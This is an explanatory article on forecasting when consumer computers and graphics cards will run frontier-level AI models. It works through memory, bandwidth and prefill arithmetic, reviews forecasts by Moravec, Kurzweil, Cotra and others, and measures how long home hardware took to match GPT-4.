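# Forecasting when consumer hardware will run frontier AI models

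## What running a model at home takes, and how a forecast is made from chip specifications

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly run in data centres that people reach over the internet. Fewer run on computers that people own, and these are weaker than the best available at any given time, known as frontier models. Hobbyists, journalists and researchers regularly try to predict when a consumer computer or graphics card will run a frontier model. Most of these forecasts start from hardware. Chip makers announce products before they sell them, and leakers add details that the makers have withheld. With a few of these numbers, anyone can estimate roughly which models a future machine will hold and how fast it will run them.

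People choosing between a subscription and a new machine want a forecast so they can decide whether to wait. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* put the price of 32 GB of memory alone at $434 in autumn 2026, almost two years of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. Companies that sell AI from data centres have more at stake, because their business depends on work going wherever computing power and memory are greatest, and on shared machines costing less per user, as Stratechery's *Thin Is In* argues. A home machine that did the same work would undercut that business. Governments care because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, expects frontier capabilities to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.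 For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the delay at six to seven months in October 2026, counting downloadable models of any size, including those too large for a home machine.

### Does the model fit?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. Models have from a few billion parameters to a few trillion. Home use depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the parameters of their best models, so no home machine can run those, whatever its specifications.

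While a model runs, its parameters have to sit in memory, together with some working data. So the capacity test is a sum:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + context cache + overhead

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a common format for published models, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB. Most people who run one at home use quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits at some loss of quality. For quantisation to about 4 bits, Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, which brings the same model to 38 GB. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, distributes a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that takes 43 GB, according to Engadget, so 40 GB is a reasonable round figure.

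The context is everything the model has in view, meaning the prompt and whatever it has written so far. For each token of context the computer stores intermediate results so that it need not calculate them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this cache at 16 bits as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes

where layers are the model's stacked processing stages and heads are parallel units inside each. For Llama 3 70B that comes to about a third of a megabyte per token: 1.3 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens, and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, more than the quantised model itself. Designs differ a great deal here. GPT-3, whose heads each keep their own results instead of sharing them, would need 618 GB for the longer context.

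The largest model that fits on a card depends on how much memory the forecaster sets aside for context, and so partly on a guess about how people will use the model. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, holds a model of about 27 billion parameters. The RTX 5090, with 32 GB and a price under $2,500 when Epoch AI wrote, holds about 40 billion. Both estimates set aside 6.6 GB for the cache for a context of 8,000 tokens. Patel and Singh's formula gives 1.3 GB for Llama 3 70B at the same length and precision, and with a cache that small, the RTX 5090 could hold more than 50 billion parameters. Some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI estimates that they need a 15 GB cache, which by the same arithmetic lowers the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters.

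Graphics cards have a small amount of their own fast memory. Apple's computers and some recent PCs instead have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. *SiliconBench* (2026), a benchmark of software for running models on such machines, notes that consumer versions now reach 512 GB, an amount once confined to data centres. The operating system and other programs use some of this memory.

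### How fast will it answer?

A computer runs a model in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it has to read all the parameters in use out of memory. It does very little with each one before moving on, so the processor mostly waits. What limits writing speed is therefore memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that the processor can read:

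tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the speed limits set by arithmetic and by memory for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. The card's arithmetic would allow roughly 10,000 tokens a second. Its memory delivers 2,039 GB a second and the model takes 14 GB, so memory limits a single user to about 145 tokens a second.

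The M5 Max, a laptop chip that Apple (2026) announced in March, has up to 128 GB of unified memory and 614 GB/s of bandwidth. A dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token, takes up 40 GB if it has 70 billion parameters at about 4 bits each, so it fits easily. The chip has to read all 40 GB for each token, which limits it to about 15 tokens per second (614 / 40). A very long context lowers this limit because the chip also has to read the cache for each token. With 128,000 tokens held at 16 bits, it reads about 83 GB per token, and the limit falls to about 7 tokens per second.

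Chips with the same name can differ in speed and memory. Apple lists a second M5 Max with fewer graphics cores, 460 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 36 GB of memory, which is too little to hold the 40 GB model.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model, its active parameters, processes each token. With 5 billion active parameters at the same precision, the computer reads about 2.9 GB per token, and the ceiling on the 614 GB/s machine rises to roughly 215 tokens per second, fourteen times that of the dense model. The design saves no memory, though, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and, as Patel and Singh point out, all of them have to stay loaded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time and still takes up 14 GB.

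This is why a buyer learns little from a claim about memory capacity alone. In May 2026 AMD advertised PC processors that could run "300 billion parameter models locally". A dense model of that size takes about 160 GB at 4 bits, so a machine with 300 GB/s of bandwidth would generate fewer than two tokens a second. The same machine might run a mixture-of-experts model of that size fast enough to be pleasant to use.

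Dense models run quite close to the theoretical ceiling on real machines. Haberl's *Single-User Inference Card* collects measurements of a dense 27-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia workstation card, which reached 86 to 88 percent of the theoretical speed. Mixtures of experts fall much further short. A model with 13 billion active parameters, running on an AMD data-centre card, reached 67 tokens per second against a ceiling of about 660. The processor had to start 1,970 separate small programs for each token, which took about 5.8 milliseconds regardless of memory speed. Much of the remaining time went on pieces of work too small to fill the chip. If a home machine had the same 5.8-millisecond overhead, the 215 tokens per second in the example would fall to about 95. This figure is only illustrative, because the overhead depends on the chip and on the inference engine, the program that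 runs the model. But bandwidth alone is generally a worse predictor of speed for models that read fewer bytes per token.

Prefill is the part that forecasts most often leave out. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so

prefill time ≈ prompt tokens × 2 × active parameters ÷ usable operations per second

"Usable" matters because chips rarely sustain the speed on their data sheets. An Apple test gives a rough figure for the M5 family. The basic M5 read a 4,096-token prompt with a dense 14-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds, which works out to more than 11 trillion operations a second. The M5 Max has up to four times as many graphics cores, so if speed grows in proportion, it sustains about 45 trillion.

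| On a machine with 614 GB/s and 45 trillion usable operations per second | Dense model, 70 billion parameters | Mixture of experts, 120 billion parameters, 5 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | 40 GB | 69 GB |
| Bytes read per token | 40 GB | 2.9 GB |
| Ceiling on writing speed | 15 tokens/s | 215 tokens/s |
| Time to read a 10,000-token prompt | 31 seconds | 2 seconds |
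| Time to write 20,000 tokens at the ceiling | 22 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Whether these speeds are good enough depends on the task. By Engadget's rule of thumb, five to ten tokens per second keep pace with a reader, so the dense model would be fast enough for chat, but the same speed would be too slow for a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before the user has an answer.

Apple's test also shows that the two limits can improve by different amounts. Between the M4 and the M5, memory bandwidth rose by 28 percent, and the new laptop generated text 19 to 27 percent faster. The M5 also gained new circuits for matrix arithmetic, and the wait for the first token became 3.3 to 4 times shorter. A forecast therefore needs memory bandwidth to predict how fast a machine writes and matrix arithmetic speed to predict how long it takes to start.

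These rules have exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialised chips, found that memory starts to limit prefill when prompts are very short or very long, and that computing speed starts to limit decode when a machine serves many requests at once. A single user at home rarely runs many requests at once but often uses long documents, for which the prefill formula underestimates the time needed. Programmers have also worked around the limits with methods such as keeping only the most-used experts in fast memory, storing some parameters in fewer bits than others, and having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

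### From a leaked bus width to a predicted speed

Bandwidth itself follows from two numbers that often leak early. One is the width of the memory bus, the number of bits that the chip can move to or from memory in parallel. The other is the speed of the memory, in transfers per second:

bandwidth = bus width in bits × transfers per second ÷ 8

An ordinary desktop PC with two channels of DDR5 memory has a 128-bit bus running at 6,400 million transfers per second, which gives 102 GB/s. Readers can also use the formula to check published specifications. *Why VRAM and Memory Bandwidth are Key for Powering Local AI*, a guide from the retailer Micro Center, lists Apple's M3 Ultra chip with a 512-bit bus and 819 GB/s. The bus is actually 1,024 bits wide, since 512 bits at that chip's memory speed would give only 410 GB/s.

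In February 2026 a leaker posted only the word "LPDDR6", the name of a new memory standard. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's future 'Medusa Halo' APUs could use LPDDR6 RAM* took it to refer to a future AMD processor and estimated the memory bandwidth by multiplying memory speed by bus width. The result was 460.8 GB/s with the 256-bit bus of the current chips, or 691.2 GB/s with a 384-bit bus, which an older rumour had mentioned. HotHardware's *AMD Medusa Halo With Up To 24 Cores May Use LPDDR6* assumed the wider bus and a range of memory speeds, and got 512 to 691 GB/s. It also noted that the leaker had been posting about a phone chip. AMD had not confirmed any of this.

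| Machine | Bus width | Million transfers per second | Bandwidth | Ceiling with a dense 40 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop PC, two channels of DDR5 | 128 bits | 6,400 | 102 GB/s | 2.6 tokens/s |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max (machines from about $1,500) | 256 bits | 8,000 | 256 GB/s | 6.4 tokens/s |
| AMD Medusa Halo, rumoured, same bus | 256 bits | 14,400 | 461 GB/s | 11.5 tokens/s |
| AMD Medusa Halo, rumoured, wider bus | 384 bits | 14,400 | 691 GB/s | 17 tokens/s |
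| Apple M3 Ultra | 1,024 bits | 6,400 | 819 GB/s | 20 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (under $2,500) | 512 bits | 28,000 | 1,792 GB/s | does not fit in 32 GB |

The multiplication is sound, but its inputs are guesses, and a small change in one of them changes the result a lot. Before the RTX 5090 came out, the leaker kopite7kimi suggested that its bus would be much like the previous generation's, which TechPowerUp took to mean 384 bits. In March 2024 Tom's Hardware reported a leaked figure of 512 bits and added that bus width alone meant little for performance. The card shipped with a 512-bit bus. With the same memory and a 384-bit bus, it would have had a quarter less bandwidth.

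### The forecast as a chain

A forecast of a frontier model at home usually runs like this:

leaked or announced specification → release date → price → model that fits → speed → "frontier model at home by year X"

Some forecasts stop at the first step, extrapolating chip specifications. In a thread on a programmers' forum, *When will running reasonably powerful LLMs locally be realistic/achievable*, one participant compared three generations of Nvidia's Jetson computers and extended the trend to 2031. Arithmetic speed had risen from 30 to 200 to 2,000 trillion operations a second, and memory had doubled each time. The post leaves out memory bandwidth, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a model would generate text on any of these machines.

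Feng's *Local AI's Inflection Point*, a blog post from spring 2026, makes a complete forecast and arrives at 2027. Its main machine is the DGX Station, a deskside Nvidia workstation. It expects the version with Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, to have "something like" 288 GB of fast memory and about 20 TB/s of bandwidth. This assumes that the workstation will get more or less the full data-centre chip. In the previous generation, the B300 chip has 288 GB and 8 TB/s in a data centre, but the DGX Station has only 252 GB and 7.1 TB/s.

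Feng expects the Rubin station in the first half of 2027 if it ships on schedule, because Nvidia usually releases one new generation a year. If it is late, he would buy the older station at a discount.

The machine costs $100,000 to $180,000, which is within a small company's budget but far beyond a household's. Price is also the easiest part of the forecast to get wrong, because it depends on markets and is hard to predict from a chip's design. In 2025, Micro Center said that 128 GB of DDR5 memory cost less than $400. By autumn 2026, 32 GB cost $434, according to Engadget.

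Feng expects the best open-weight models of 2027 to be either dense, with 200 to 400 billion parameters, or mixtures of experts with more than a trillion. A dense model with 400 billion parameters takes about 200 GB at 4 bits, which fits in the station's 288 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from April 2026, needs around 600 GB at 4 bits according to Engadget, so most of it would have to sit in slower memory. The forecast therefore implicitly assumes that developers will build the kind of model that fits the machine.

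The post overestimates the memory bandwidth needed for interactive use, which it puts on the order of 22 TB/s. At that bandwidth, the decode formula gives 110 tokens per second for a 200 GB dense model, many times faster than anyone reads. The station that began shipping in March 2026 has a ceiling of about 35 tokens per second with the same model. If the 400-billion-parameter dense model is the right one to plan for, the hardware for it existed a year before the forecast date.

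If each of the five links before the conclusion independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about one time in three. Real links are not independent, since a memory shortage, for example, both delays products and raises their prices. A forecast can also come true for a reason its author never considered, such as the release of a better small model. How likely that is depends heavily on what "frontier" means in the last link.

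### A fixed target and a moving one

"A frontier model at home" can mean that a home machine matches the best models of a stated date, or that it matches whatever models are best at the time. Feng's post uses the first meaning. Its target is the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model available when he wrote, and it leaves the most advanced reasoning and agent work to paid services.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 by late 2027, then about 18 months away, and called the estimate conservative. GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, far too many for a 32 GB card, so Osman expected a later, smaller model to match it. For the pace, he cited a study of 51 open models which found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a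 half months. Getting from 744 billion to the 40 billion that the card can hold takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months, so on that trend his date is conservative. But the study tested base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants, on five benchmarks. Osman also did not name a test for "GLM 5.2-class", so people may well disagree in late 2027 about whether he was right.

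In this kind of forecast, the models that run at home can improve even if the hardware stays the same. In Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best score on a top-end MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 while the hardware barely changed. Models that run at home have also been quick to match a given frontier model. In April 2026 Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model that needs 17 to 20 GB, scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That equaled the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, at its medium setting.

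The leading cloud models scored 57 in the same rankings, so they were still 15 points ahead. Osman thinks this gap will keep shrinking but never close. Meanwhile, the best open-weight models are getting bigger. Kimi K3, which followed K2.6 in July 2026, scored 57, behind only one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 TB, nearly three times the 512 GB of the largest unified-memory machines.

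## Early forecasts from computing power: Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra

Before frontier models existed, forecasters compared home computers with the human brain. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find the year when about $1,000 would buy a computer that fast. Those years have now arrived or are close, so people can check the forecasts.

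### Moravec's retina

The best-known estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, detecting edges and movement at a million points in each. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per point to do the same.

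1 million points × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Matching it at chess would therefore have taken an ordinary computer about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth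 would have sounded just as plausible.

He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, by counting one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. This fitted a rule of thumb that a well-balanced computer has about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS.

Moravec estimated the date from past growth in computing capacity, which had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. A robotics program in 1998 could draw on about 500 MIPS, so the target was between 17 and 18 doublings away. Reaching it by 2030 would allow 22 months per doubling, much longer than the 12 months or so he saw at the time.

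Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power changed more than his forecast date. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he put it at one trillion operations per second in the 1970s and ten trillion in the 1980s. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach ten trillion by 2020 or 2030. He raised the estimate to 100 trillion in the 1990s, after scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The price of computing was falling faster by then, so despite the higher target he could lower the machine's price to $1,000 and still predict 2030.

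### Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He nevertheless expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power sooner, around 2023.

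Kurzweil got the earlier date from a steeper curve. He argued that better computers help engineers design the next ones, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. From 2000 on, he also counted only the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. That assumption alone brought the date forward by about six years. In his 2005 book, he halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10,000 trillion calculations per second.

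### What a gaming card delivers

Graphics cards are the fairest test because they give home buyers the most arithmetic for the money. The table compares the two targets with Nvidia's top gaming cards at their launch prices, though shops have often charged more.

| | Operations per second | Advertised low-precision operations per second | Memory | Price | Price in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
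| Moravec's target, before 2030 | 100 trillion | | 100 TB | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Kurzweil's target, around 2023 | | 20,000 trillion | | $1,000 | about $920 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, October 2022 | 83 trillion | 1,321 trillion | 24 GB | $1,599 | about $870 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, January 2025 | 105 trillion | 3,352 trillion | 32 GB | $1,999 | about $1,030 |

Moravec's processing forecast did very well. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 bought his 100 trillion operations per second in early 2025, about 27 years after he wrote and comfortably before 2030. The comparison is a bit generous because an instruction on a 1990s processor is not quite equivalent to an arithmetic operation on a graphics card. The card reaches full speed only when it performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, and it still needs the rest of a computer to run.

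Moravec's memory forecast was off by a factor of about 3,000. He believed that customers would keep memory and speed in proportion by spending each additional dollar on whichever would help more, but gaming cards did not keep the two in proportion. He probably also greatly overestimated how much memory was needed, since even a model as large as Kimi K3 takes up only about 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

Kurzweil's forecast was too early. In 2023 the best gaming card fell short of his figure by a factor of 240 in ordinary arithmetic, or about 15 in low-precision operations, which are closer to what he had in mind. By 2025 the low-precision gap had narrowed to a factor of 6, although Nvidia's low-precision figures are marketing numbers that real programs rarely reach. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts' reconstruction of his 2005 argument, gives his forecast for the early 2030s as 100,000 trillion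 calculations per second for $1,000. The RTX 5090 offers about a sixtieth of that per dollar, counting low-precision operations.

Each target depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and nobody knows the right figure to within a factor of a thousand. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it. He concluded in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that 1,000 trillion operations per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He considered estimates from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion plausible, and put the chance that more than a billion trillion is needed at under 10 percent.

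Carlsmith also explains why the earlier figures differ so much. The retina does far more than detect edges and movement. For example, it adapts to light and can anticipate motion. The brain is a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure by those ratios gives 1 trillion to 1,000 trillion calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals need much more arithmetic, and scaling those up gives 10,000 trillion or more. Kurzweil's figure is high mainly because he assumes 200 calculations per second for each connection. Carlsmith thinks a neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, though he allows up to 100 operations for each signal that arrives at a synapse.

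An error like this changes the forecast date surprisingly little. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, a brain estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast about five years too early. Carlsmith's whole plausible range of brain estimates corresponds to about twenty years of such growth. So a hardware date can be roughly right even when the brain estimate behind it is badly wrong, and Moravec's success with the date is not much evidence for his retina calculation.

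### What ran on the cards, and where it came from

The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 with almost as much computing power as Moravec had called for. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. The version with 13 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so it fits on the card. Meta reported that this version beat GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, on most benchmarks, but it only continued text and had not been trained as an assistant. By April 2026 the same card could run Qwen3.5 27B, which matched GPT-5 at its medium setting.

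The RTX 4090 did as many operations per second in 2026 as in 2022, so a forecast that predicts ability directly from operations per second can't account for any of the improvement. Most of the card's computing capacity also went unused. It reads 1,008 GB of memory per second, so by the decode formula it writes at most about 78 tokens per second with the 13 GB model. That takes about 2 trillion operations per second, or 2.4 percent of its capacity.

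These models were not trained on gaming cards. According to Meta, training LLaMA-13B took 135,168 hours of work on Nvidia's A100 data-centre card, which is more than 15 years on a single card or 66 hours on Meta's cluster of 2,048. The model processed a trillion tokens of text, and each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. An RTX 4090 generating text continuously at its top speed would need about 1,200 years to use as much computation as the training did.

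Moravec predicted this division. He expected big computers at the factory, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of a robot's own, to do the learning, and every robot to get a copy of the result. His ratio was close for LLaMA. An A100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic about as fast as an RTX 4090, so Meta's cluster had the power of about 2,000 gaming cards. The ratio had grown to nearly 50,000 by 2024, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 newer cards, each about three times as fast.

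Moravec's curve shows when people can afford to run a mind, and it assumes that somebody will have found the program by then or soon after. Kurzweil made the same assumption, although he called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most compelling route to the software was to scan a brain in detail and copy its design, with blood-cell-sized robots doing the scanning by 2030. He also mentioned in passing that computers might learn to read and then go through the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened.

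Moravec argued that the software would follow once the hardware was fast enough. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and the field made little progress. When their computers got faster, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles. His former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked ideas. The history of neural networks supports Moravec. According to Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt believed in 1964 that networks with many layers would overcome the limits of his single-layer machine. Such networks needed more computing power and data than anyone had, and they came into wide use only in the 2010s.

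In that story, though, the hardware that mattered was what researchers trained on, and a household computer, however fast, would not bring the program any nearer. The Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, written around 2008, raised the possibility that cheap machines would be ready first and that the "secret sauce" would then arrive all at once, when those machines were already widespread. Owners of gaming cards experienced a milder version of this, as a series of better programs came out for machines they already had.

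In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines capable of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected them to become cheap. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and kept that date in his 2024 book.

### Cotra's change of method

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, put the training run at the centre of the forecast. Her draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, asks when somebody will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That happens in the first year when

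spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020

Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which reach the same result with less computation. Cotra used the brain only to work out the number of operations needed, for which she had six estimates, or anchors. The simplest is the computation a person's brain does while growing up. At Carlsmith's 1,000 trillion operations per second, thirty years come to about 10²⁴ operations. Engineers rarely match nature's efficiency, so the estimate has to be higher than that. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, her median for this anchor is about 10²⁸ operations, and she gives the anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

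She put the most weight on anchors that assume a neural network about as large as the brain and estimate how much data it would need to learn from. Those estimates depend heavily on whether it must learn tasks that take seconds or tasks that take years. Another anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system in the history of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes how the anchors together get 90 percent of the weight, while the last 10 percent covers the chance that none of them is enough. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

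Cotra forecast a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and raised the probability for 2036 from 15 to 35 percent, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She reasoned that an AI that automates most AI research would speed up everything else, and that it might need to learn only short tasks. She had also underestimated how many operations a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

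Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, explains what went wrong, using John Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, the parts most like Moravec's and Kurzweil's work. She underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year when the actual gain was about 200 percent. Together, her inputs implied that effective computation, meaning operations adjusted for better methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

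Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested mostly on one study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. But matching a 2012 program was an easy target with little room left for improvement, and methods at the frontier were improving much faster. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Anyone forecasting when AI will run on home hardware also has difficulty estimating algorithmic progress, which researchers have recently tried to measure by separating the gains from better chips and better models.

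When Crox put the real growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, it forecast 2030. Alexander takes this as a partial vindication of the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation the task needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander answers that the anchors hardly matter, since keeping only the most plausible one gives about the same result. This shows that the model is stable, but nobody can check the computation requirement until somebody has built the AI. The 2030 forecast also agrees only with what many people in the field expect as of 2026, which is weaker evidence than agreeing with what happened.

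Those expectations have kept moving earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts felt much too conservative by March.

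### The case for forecasting from hardware

The price trend has held for decades. According to Kurzweil's 2024 book, the computing power a dollar bought rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion after inflation between 1969 and 2016, doubling every 18 months. Since 2005 it has risen by a factor of 11,200, doubling about every 16 months. Growth has remained exponential but has not accelerated as Kurzweil's theory predicts. By his own account, computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year in the 1990s. Had that pace continued, the gain since 2005 would have been more than 20 times as large.

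His figures track the best value achieved on any machine, and a long trend like this is a poor guide to the next consumer product. From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, speed on ordinary arithmetic rose by 27 percent and the launch price by 25 percent, so buyers got almost no more of this speed per dollar after more than two years. The low-precision speed rose to two and a half times its earlier level, partly because Nvidia had begun counting operations on smaller numbers.

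Hardware forecasters also came closer than most of their contemporaries on when intelligent machines would arrive. Moravec wrote in 1998 that many AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and found a few centuries more believable. According to Alexander, most discussion in 2026 puts the date between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so Moravec's 2050 now looks late. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, made a more modest defense of Cotra's method. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method is useful for setting limits on the date.

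A 2022 forecasting tournament provides one fairly direct comparison of Cotra's method with human judgement. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, estimated several of the inputs to her model and also the probability of transformative AI by 2070. Their median probability was 3.75 percent. Cotra's model gives about 35 percent when run on their inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

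## GPT-4 on a gaming card: forecasting from the lag behind the frontier

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all had to estimate how much computation intelligence takes. Other forecasters avoid that question by starting from an AI model that already exists. They measure how long home machines took to catch up with earlier frontier models, and add the delay to the new model's release date:

date at home = date at the frontier + lag

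The lag is the time between when the best available model reaches some level of ability and when a model that runs on a specified consumer machine reaches it. Forecasting from the lag assumes only that it will stay roughly constant, and requires no theory of why small models improve.

### When a gaming card matched GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and never published its size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that it had 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits that is about 970 GB, the memory of 40 RTX 4090 cards. The memory of Nvidia's top gaming card grew from 24 GB to 32 GB in a little over two years. At that pace it would take almost thirty years for a single card to hold GPT-4, so a forecast based on memory alone would have been useless.

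Some people bet on a much earlier date. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* lists several play-money markets on the question. Around mid-2024 (a date inferred from the other prices in the listing), traders gave a 35 percent chance that a model as capable as GPT-4 would run on one RTX 4090 by March 2025. They gave a 13 percent chance that an open model with fewer than 20 billion parameters would beat GPT-4 on most language benchmarks by the end of 2024.

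Whether they were right depends on the measure. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. LMArena rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each measure, the table shows the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 among those that Epoch AI scored and that fit on an RTX 4090.

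| Measure | GPT-4's score | First match on a 24 GB card | Date | Months after March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 31 (June 2023 version) | Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion parameters: 33 | April 2024 | 13 |
| LMArena | 1,275 (June 2023 version) | Gemma 2 27B: 1,286 | June 2024 | 15 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (March 2023 version) | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters: 131 | December 2024 | 21 |
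| LMArena | 1,314 (November 2023 version) | Gemma 3 27B: 1,363 | March 2025 | 24 |

The first date is the least convincing. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and GPT-4 did not score far above that. Phi-3 Medium was also 74 points behind GPT-4 on LMArena. Phi-4's lead on the Epoch index is within the margin of error, and LMArena voters still rated it slightly below GPT-4. A fair answer is between June 2024 and March 2025.

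Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, judged from his own use that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was a GPT-4 class model (*I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, 2024). He ran it that December on a 64 GB MacBook Pro he had bought in January 2023. The model is too large for a gaming card.

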